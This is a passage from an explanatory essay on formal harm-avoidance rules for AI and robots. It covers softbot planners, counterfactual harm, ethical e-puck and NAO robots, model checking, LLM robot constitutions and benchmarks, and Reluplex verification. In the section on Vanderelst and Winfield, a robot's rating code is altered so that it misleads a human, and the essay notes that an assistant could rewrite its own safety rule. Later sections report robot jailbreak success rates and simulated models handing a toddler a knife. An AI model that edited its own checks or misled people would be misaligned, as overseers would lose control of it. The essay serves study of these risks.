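                  it is true in all of W₁, ..., Wₙ

restore(C):       for every f, if C(f) is true in W₀,
                  it is true in Wₙ, or the goal requires it to be false
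```

Dont-disturb rules are for safety, and restore rules are for tidiness. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and restore(compressed(f)) makes it compress them again before it finishes. Dont-disturb rules override human orders, as the First Law does, and human orders override restore rules.

Both rules use the initial state as the standard. If someone lost a file last week and had no copy, C is already false for that file, and the softbot has no duty to recover it. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule at once, so these rules can never contradict one another. A deadlock like Speedy's cannot arise between them either, because the softbot can always refuse the order.

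### A small plan worked by hand

Suppose the disk holds 1,000 megabytes and is 94% full. A 50-megabyte file, paper.tex, has no copy on tape. The planner considers deleting it, which would reduce disk use to 89%.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deletion makes "paper.tex is on the disk" false. The condition "on tape or on the disk" then fails exactly when paper.tex is not on tape. Because that could happen, the planner has to try one of four repairs:

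- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure they don't arise. This fails because the delete command always deletes.
- Evade it, by making the rest of the condition true. This works if the planner can put a copy on tape first.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

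The planner chooses evasion and adds a copying step before the deletion:

| State | On tape | On the disk | Condition | Disk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₀, at the start | no | yes | true | 94% |
| W₁, after copying | yes | yes | true | 94% |
| W₂, after deleting | yes | no | true | 89% |

The order of the steps matters because if the planner deleted the file first, the condition would be false in W₁, and no later step could repair that. If the softbot has no tape drive, it must find another file to remove or refuse the instruction.

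Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. Finding a safe plan may still take much longer than finding any plan, and the search might never end. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these checks, because the planner only checks finite plans that it builds itself from listed actions. When a plan still has unfilled blanks, the check remains sound but may be incomplete, so it can be too cautious.

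Restore rules are harder to satisfy fully. The planner first finds a safe plan for the order and then adds steps to clean up. If it chose an action that makes an irreversible mess, it leaves that mess, even if a tidier action would also have carried out the order. Weld and Etzioni found that this did not happen in the cases they studied, since most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

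### Risk and inaction

The planner's model of the world does not include chance. If the tape drive silently fails once in 10,000 copies, the plan above has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the only copy of paper.tex. A rule that forbids any such risk would stop the softbot from ever deleting a file that matters, even after copying it to ten tapes. Otherwise, somebody has to choose how much risk to allow.

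*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies such a limit to an AI that makes predictions. The designers specify a harmful event, and a guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would raise the estimated log-odds of that event by at least α. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) If the probability of harm is 1% without the prediction and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the prediction. This approach assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and the paper states that cases in which silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

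Weld and Etzioni left out inaction for similar reasons. They considered extending their rules to other people, so that the softbot would also prevent Sam from deleting Sam's only copy. But the softbot doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, or when Sam has finished, and it might undo work that Sam wanted. They also expected users to find such vigilance "extremely annoying". The softbot might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent in a world it cannot fully observe.

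A planner can obey a ban by checking only the actions in its plan, but a duty to prevent harm also requires it to consider the actions it leaves out. With 20 possible commands and ten steps, there are about 10 trillion sequences to consider, any of which might have prevented the loss of someone's file.

Leaving out the duty doesn't bring back the problem of the falling weight from "Little Lost Robot" in the planner's simplified world, because nothing there moves unless the softbot moves it. In the real world, weights fall and people save new files while a plan is running. A document that the owner creates after the start has no protection under dont-disturb, because C was false for it in W₀.

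### Harm as a comparison

A more general definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this into a formula. Let U(a) measure how well a person fares if the agent takes action a, and let d be a default action, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm of a is then the average, over everyone it might affect, of

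max(0, U(d) − U(a))

The maximum with 0 means that one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction, which is equally common among patients who would have recovered anyway. For 100 patients, the results are:

| | 50 who would live untreated | 50 who would die untreated | Survivors | Harmed |
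|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 | 10 |

If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. To build in this preference, the researchers subtract λ times the harm from each action's score, where λ measures the agent's aversion to harm.

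That aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 kills only 15% of patients and cures the rest, with an expected harm of 0.075. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, below treatment 1's 0.8. The agent would choose treatment 1 and accept five more deaths per 100 patients to avoid causing any itself. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether that is right, and the formula only makes the tradeoff explicit.

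### Objections to the formula

The formula needs facts that cannot be observed in any experiment, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A trial of either treatment would show only that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with any number of harmed patients from 0 to 20 per 100. The 0 and the 10 in the table come from assumptions about how the treatments work. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider this a serious weakness and prefer to compare average outcomes, which a trial can measure. But average outcomes cannot distinguish the two treatments, which the formula was introduced to do.

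They also construct a case with three options for tuberculosis. If we count how many patients do better under one option than another, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The ranking is circular because the count ignores the size of each gain or loss, and because the standard of comparison changes each time. Richens and colleagues' score avoids this circularity as long as the default stays fixed, since every option then gets a single number. The circularity could return if each newly approved treatment became the next default.

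The choice of default is a larger problem. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard treatment and a patient dies of the allergy. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if the default is the standard treatment, there is no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that here it should be no treatment. That baseline gives the expected answer, but someone had to know the answer already to choose it.

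Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have caused a better one. A waiter who gets no tip has suffered harm where tips are normal, but not where nobody expects them. Their test for causes can also hold some facts fixed. For example, a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

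Richens and colleagues answer with a counterexample. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery must count as harm, so the default level has to be above the well-being of a man who has been robbed. But then Alice also harmed Bob merely by keeping her own clubs, which is the same problem as with the inaction clause.

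### A rule in prose or in symbols

Makers of language models can avoid these definitions by writing the rule in ordinary language. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's Claude that lists considerations such as the probability of harm, how severe and reversible it is, and whether Claude would cause it directly. These include much of what Weld and Etzioni left out. Claude is also supposed to weigh harms against benefits, but the guidance gives no formula for doing so.

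*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested the Three Laws as instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. On questions where all the human judges agreed, the model's answers matched theirs 85.2% of the time, but only 65.4% in an adversary mode. Versions of the laws that Gemini had amended one, two, five or ten times all did worse in that mode, at 41.8% to 57.8%. A model can interpret "harm" sensibly in most cases, but nobody can prove that it always will.

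Because the rule is a formula, someone could prove that every plan the softbot produces satisfies dont-disturb(on tape or on the disk). The proof would be useful because it would cover every order and every set of files that fits the planner's assumptions. But suppose the softbot also had a command that empties a file and keeps its name, and the planner used it on paper.tex. Disk use would drop to 89% and the owner's work would be lost. The proof would still be correct, because the file would remain on the disk and the condition would stay true throughout.

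The owners can change the condition to "on tape or with its contents unchanged". That protects paper.tex from the new command, but the softbot could then satisfy the condition by copying the file to a tape, even if it has information that nobody can read that tape. The list of effects matters as much as the rule. If writing to a tape erases its earlier contents and the list omits this, the planner will destroy old copies without detecting any threat.

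People who agree on a definition of harm can still disagree about how to model the situation. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, slightly injuring its driver. If the model includes only those two options, the car did harm, but not "strict harm", because the alternative was worse. The driver claims that he would have avoided both the fence and the crash if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right, the car did strict harm under the same definition.

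The First Law doesn't define harm mathematically, so the softbot's owners can only test their formula against cases they think of, such as the emptied file. By contrast, readers of the formal proof about five-state Turing machines could compare its statement with Radó's definition of the Busy Beaver number, which was already mathematical.

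## Small robots built to keep others from harm

Weld and Etzioni left the duty to prevent harm out of their planner. This duty is easier to include for a small robot in a bare arena, because the robot has so few possible actions that it can simulate them all before it moves. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built such a robot and gave it something to protect.

Their robot, called A after Asimov, was an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and contained a "hole" of 60 by 60 centimetres that existed only in software. Only A could detect the hole. H drove straight ahead and turned away from anything its infrared sensors picked up, so A could save H by getting in its way.

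### Thirty futures every half second

Robot A chose its actions with a consequence engine, a simulator that contained A, robot H and the hole. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. It then started again from the robots' new positions.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case of four actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

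| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger to the human. Here it goes ahead right and risks a collision, because every other action lets the human fall. Standing still has a score like any other action, so the rule covers harm "through inaction" without a separate clause. If the human will fall whatever A does, all the scores in the last column are 10, so A picks an action that is safe for itself.

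In the trials, A chose among 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's destination, and a formula replaced the fixed scores. The formula favoured points close to A's destination. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, the formula more strongly favoured points close to that robot.

### One robot to save, then two

When alone, A avoided the hole in every run. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, blocked H until H turned away, and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run, although the paper gives no count.

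Then the researchers added a third robot, H2, and pointed both H and H2 at the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them 19 times (about 58%), including 3 times (9%) when it saved both, and saved neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), *On internal models part 2*, describes A's behaviour in one of these failures as "dithering". A tried to rescue both robots at once and reached neither in time, much as Speedy circled the selenium pool.

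When A did save one of the two robots, it was usually because of noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so sometimes the simulator detected danger to one of them slightly earlier, and A set off towards that one. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they considered whom to save an ethical question rather than an engineering one. That seems too scrupulous here, since a coin toss would have favoured neither robot. A always succeeded when only one robot needed saving, so with a coin toss it would probably have saved one in most of the 14 runs where it saved neither.

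A also assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. H didn't quite do that, but A corrected the error every half second. A's map of the arena was fixed in advance, so it could not have responded to a second hole.

### Checking the decision on a grid

Because thirty-three runs cannot show that the decision rule works in every situation, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rewrote the consequence engine in Java and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle, to keep the number of states finite. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans, H1 and H2, had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

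The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because they sometimes did. In some positions the hole lay between the robot and H2, and the robot could not drive straight to H2 without falling in first. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property, where "believes" means that the program has stored something as a fact:

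```
always:  if    the robot believes that H1 is in danger
         and   the robot believes it has a safe path to H1,
         then  the robot never believes that H1 is in the hole
```

They proved the same for H2. A second program then calculated probabilities from the model. H1 never fell in, but H2 fell in 71.875% of the time. The robot on the grid therefore always saved at least one human and saved both 28% of the time. In the arena, it saved at least one 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, on which the robot could cross any distance in one step. The proof is correct about the grid, but a forecast of the real robot's behaviour based on the grid would have been badly wrong.

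H2's bad luck also shows that the rule could not reject a harmless move that would leave only bad options later, because the simulator predicted only the result of a single action. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, which was safe for everyone at that moment but put the hole between itself and H2.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions and let each action have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities per action and 65,536 for all four actions together. In every case, the engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the other actions. The engine is an "ethical governor", the kind of component Wiedermann and van Leeuwen thought their theorems ruled out.

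### A decision layer that keeps a record

The proof covered a rewritten engine, not the Python program that had driven the e-pucks. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed that gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One again played the human, and the other had an extra layer of software that could override its ordinary controller. If every option from the controller would let the human get too close to a dangerous object, the layer generated three points where the robot could step into the human's path.

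The older robot had added everything up into one number, which made its choices hard to explain and verify. The new layer compares possible tasks one law at a time. It chooses the task that keeps the human further from danger. If two tasks tie on that, it chooses the one that better carries out a human's order, and if they tie again, the one that keeps the robot further from danger. Distances beyond a set threshold count as ties, so the layer ignores small differences between tasks that are all safe enough. In most of the experiments, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres.

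In the demonstrations, the robot went to a safe object when its own goal was a dangerous object, but it walked to the dangerous object when ordered to. It intercepted the "human" even when this meant disobeying an order. Bremner and colleagues report one run of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. The layer kept a time-stamped log of the stored facts, the options, their scores and the rule it applied, so an investigator could later reconstruct why the robot moved as it did.

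To verify the layer, they automatically translated its Python rules into a form that the model checker could read. In place of the world, the checker supplied every possible result of every comparison. The properties it had to prove correspond to Asimov's laws:

- If the layer selects a task, no other task was better for the human's safety.
- If another task would have followed the human's order better, the selected one was better for the human's safety.
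- If another task would have been safer for the robot, the selected one was better for the human's safety or for following the order.

The checker's work rose steeply with the number of tasks. Two tasks form one pair, and each of the three main comparisons can favour either task or neither, which gives 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27³, or 19,683, combinations from these comparisons alone.

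| What the checker covered | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, any results | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, any results | not finished | stopped after a week |
| Three tasks, consistent results | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" excludes circular results, such as task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3 and task 3 beating task 1. Without this assumption, the checker quickly found cases in which the layer selected nothing because no task beat all the others. The assumption is reasonable because real distances can't form such a circle. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of it.

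They considered three tasks enough because the layer proposes three points of its own. But in the rescue experiments it compared five tasks: the three points and the two objects. A short hand proof shows that the properties hold for any number of tasks. The layer selects a task only if it beats each of the others, and it compares them on the laws by priority. If a rejected task followed the order better, the selected one must have won on the only earlier comparison, the human's safety. The other two properties follow in the same way. The hand proof doesn't show whether the code carries out this rule, and the model checker was useful for checking that.

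### What the proof takes for granted

The checker took the comparison results as given. In the arena, they came from a four-camera tracking system and a simulation, neither of which the proof covers. In the simulation, the human walks in a straight line to some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. Its estimates of the robots' walking times were also wrong. As a result, in one run the robot arrived from the side instead of ahead of the "human", and succeeded only because it kept replanning.

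If a real person steps around the robot and carries on towards the danger, the robot fails to protect them, but all three properties remain true because it selected the task that its simulation rated best. The proof doesn't cover the motors either, so the decision is still correct even if the robot falls over on its way to the person. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, and say that verification can show only that the agent's "actions are taken for the right reasons". They also suggest software that monitors the robot in operation and reacts when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

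### One changed line

The proof also assumes that nobody changes the rule. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a NAO robot that helped another, again playing the human, choose the correct button of two. The helper predicted which button the human was walking towards and, if it was the wrong one, pointed to the other. They then changed one line of the code that rated the predicted outcomes. One change made the robot take the reward for itself, and another made it direct the human to the wrong button, although it gained nothing from this.

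All three robots could predict what a person would do equally well, and differed only in how they rated the outcomes. Vanderelst and Winfield feared that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could change how a robot rates outcomes. They considered encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, but doubted that either would stop a determined attacker. They concluded that this risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

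Leaving out the ethical rule would help only if the robot then also lacked the ability to predict people. That may have been true of a NAO robot in 2018, because its prediction software was there to implement the rule. It is much less true of a robot run by a large language model, which has learned a lot about people whether or not anyone adds a safety rule.

A model checker would reject the line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield altered, but only if someone reran the check before the robot moved. An assistant with access to its own rule could make the same change itself, without an attacker.

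### Written rules for robots run by language models

In 2009, roboticists were asked why they didn't build Asimov's laws into robots. They replied, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall this answer and point out that it no longer holds, because a robot's language model can now read rules in English. They put a list of such rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt.

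The researchers also had AI models write the rules. Given an ordinary photograph of a home or office, a model suggests something that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. The researchers combine many of these rules into a constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model rejects the instruction, cites the rule about fire hazards and proposes turning the stove off first. The robots in the earlier experiments could not have done this, because their rules were only about distances.

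The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgments of such instructions match people's. The first version drew on generated images, hospital injury reports and science fiction, and its validation set had 2,273 instructions. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement with human judges. Automatic amendment raised one generated constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Long, detailed constitutions were more robust than short ones when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised, since a short rule such as "do what is best" relies on a well-meaning reader.

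Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark several times. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, added questions about physical common sense, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026, for models that direct a robot by calling other software. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the model refuses tasks that break its operating limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close, withholds tasks that the robot's control model can't reliably perform, and asks a human when an instruction is unclear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the reasoning model released the same day is the company's safest for robots so far.

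The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, dated 10 November 2026, covers attempts to persuade a robot's model to break its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Argon's resistance as 99.5%. If that is the share of attacks that failed, one in 200 succeeded, and an attacker can usually make repeated attempts.

Researchers have tested these written rules but have not proved that any robot will follow them. Bremner and colleagues' proof, with 1,708,076 states, covered every consistent input to their layer for three tasks, while the benchmarks cover only a sample of situations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone.

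Two recent tests of other companies' models suggest how large the difference between judging and acting can be. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the result means that a model's written answers about knives and toddlers are weak evidence of what it will do when it has to recognise both through a camera.

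The other test used real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three AI models received five deliberately hazardous instructions over 300 trials and explicitly refused 22 times. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task, and two came from the other 280 trials. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the task, so these figures don't measure how often the robots acted harmfully.

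Popular AI concludes that refusals are a weak boundary and that the machines need hard physical limits. Such limits can work like the backup folder's permissions. For example, a separate controller could cap an arm's force and speed, whatever commands the language model sends. The cap would not protect the toddler, though, because a robot can hand over a knife slowly and gently.

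## Neural networks with proofs, from aircraft avoidance to general AI

Nobody has proved that a robot run by a language model will follow its written rules. For much smaller neural networks, a program can prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that no tester would think to try. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the certified computers on aircraft. Engineers therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

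Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The drone follows the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

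Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so untested inputs always remain between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can cover all of these inputs.

### A rule in words and in symbols

One of their rules concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, the rule is:

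```
if    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
      v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960,
then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder as seen from the drone, and ψ is the angle between their headings. Both angles are in radians, so a ψ close to π (about 3.14) means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second.

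Reluplex searches for an input that meets the conditions and breaks the rule. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on that input and see the violation. If it finishes without finding one, the rule holds. These are some of the results:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
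| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false | 11 hours |

Simulations had already suggested that the network disagreed with the original table, and the violation in the last row confirmed it. Katz and colleagues planned to correct the disagreement by retraining the network, which would mean proving its rules again. Repeating all the successful runs in the study would have taken about ten days of computing.

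The 35 failures in the third row had a different cause. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the rule rather than the networks.

A proved rule can also be weaker than it seems. In the first row, the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof guarantees that the network advises a turn, but not that the turn comes in time. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of how aircraft move, to verify that following the advice avoids a collision. They also warned that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be sound.

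### Two cases for every neuron

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and this output:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick check follows the range of possible values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to confirm the rule, because the check treats the two ReLUs as independent, although x and −x can't both be positive.

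Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives the exact answer. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = −x. Either way y is at most 1, so the rule holds.

With n of these units, each with its own input, there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs. If the network only adds up their outputs, a verifier can treat each unit separately, with two cases for each. But if later layers mix the units, the verifier may have to consider every combination. For 300 ReLUs, that could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

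Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. During the search, it lets a ReLU's output temporarily disagree with its input, then corrects the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Checking the rule about the approaching intruder took 52,080 splits across all 42 networks.

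### A logic puzzle inside a network

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding whether some input breaks a rule is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and if a fast method for finding solutions would give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such fast method exists.

To prove this, Katz and colleagues turned a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose which variables are true so that every clause is true. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes:

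1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 if at least one part is 1. The network adds the results for all n clauses. The output can therefore equal n if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for analysing networks would solve every such puzzle quickly.

The argument works only if every input is 0 or 1, or very close to one of them, and the published proof did not ensure this. It required relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. An input of 0.5 meets this condition because both terms are 0. With every input at 0.5, every clause comes out as 1 even if the puzzle has no solution. The condition relu(x − ½) + relu(½ − x) = ½ works because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Its left side is the tiny network from above applied to x − ½.

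*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fixed this step and another gap in the proof, so the result still holds. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single layer.

NP-completeness is a much milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, because a verifier with enough time can always reach the right answer about a fixed ReLU network by checking every case. As with ordinary programs, though, confirming a violation is much easier than confirming compliance.

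### How large the networks have become

Verification programs now compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 groups of problems. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion does not mean that any team solved the problems about it. Teams earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing.

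Many of the problems concerned robustness, meaning that small changes to an input must not change the network's answer. For VGGNet16, the changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values in the image. Others involved checking whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the lines and generators, or whether a controller keeps a small flying robot stable.

Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because they are transformers, a more complicated design than plain layers of ReLUs. The competition included problems about two transformers that classify images, with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification manageable, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The teams had to determine whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could change the label.

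The competition included no large language model. The closest problem used a network with about 4,000 weights that classifies sentences. Outside the competition, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The transformers' only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers, so "correct" had an exact definition. Nobody has a formula that defines what it means to follow a rule such as "never give harmful advice".

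### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Some researchers still want to extend proofs to general AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only path to controllable general AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They expected AI to find the proofs and to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. A small, simple program would then check the proofs, as Coq did for the five-state Turing machines.

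David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

They also proposed that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

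Suppose a neural network controls the pump of a storm-water tank that holds 100 cubic metres. In the world model, between 0 and 4 cubic metres flow in each minute, and the pump can remove up to 6. The level after each minute is the old level plus the inflow minus the amount pumped. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cubic metres.

The network may be too large to analyse, so the engineers add a guard that runs the pump at full power whenever a minute starts with the level above 96. The verifier can then prove the specification with two cases. If the level is 96 or less, it will be at most 100 a minute later, even if the network leaves the pump off. If the level is above 96 but no more than 100, the pump removes 6 cubic metres while at most 4 flow in, so the level falls. So a tank that starts at or below 100 stays at or below 100. Like the filter that protects the backup,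 the guard works whatever the network does, as long as the network can't change the guard.

The proof is correct, but the tank can still overflow because the world model calculates the level only once a minute. If the tank holds 99 cubic metres and 4 more arrive in the first few seconds, water spills before the pump can remove it. The engineers can fix this by starting the guard at 92. The level at the start of each minute then never exceeds 96, so a sudden inflow of 4 cubic metres just fits.

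The specification has a gap too. It doesn't restrict where the pump sends the water, so a network could satisfy it by flooding a neighboring street.

The inflow limit is also an assumption about the weather. Suppose the engineers know only that the inflow exceeds 4 cubic metres in at most one minute in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the proof now guarantees only that the chance of an overflow in a year is at most about 53%. To reduce that bound to one in a thousand, they would have to show that such a minute occurs at most once in 1,000 years. By the same statistics as for the file-tidying assistant's test runs, this would take about 3,000 years of records with no such minute. Fitting an inlet pipe too narrow to carry more than 4 cubic metres a minute would be much easier.

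### Objections to guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson raised this problem more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. In Dickson's view, the AI threats people fear most are also too complex to model, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, proving that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody would require a far more accurate model of the human body than any that exists.

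One reply is that the model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it errs on the side of caution. The tank's model, for example, assumes only an upper limit on the rainfall. But caution also makes a system less useful. The guard at 92 leaves less of the tank for storing water, and a model of the human body that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out every new medicine.

Engineers can also shape the surroundings to fit the model, as with the inlet pipe, or watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes using software to check during operation whether observations still match the model, and certifying a main controller together with a monitor and a backup controller. Monitoring would work well for the tank, where a sensor could detect an unusually high inflow before the water reached the top. It would not help with the molecule if the first sign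 of an error was a patient getting sick.

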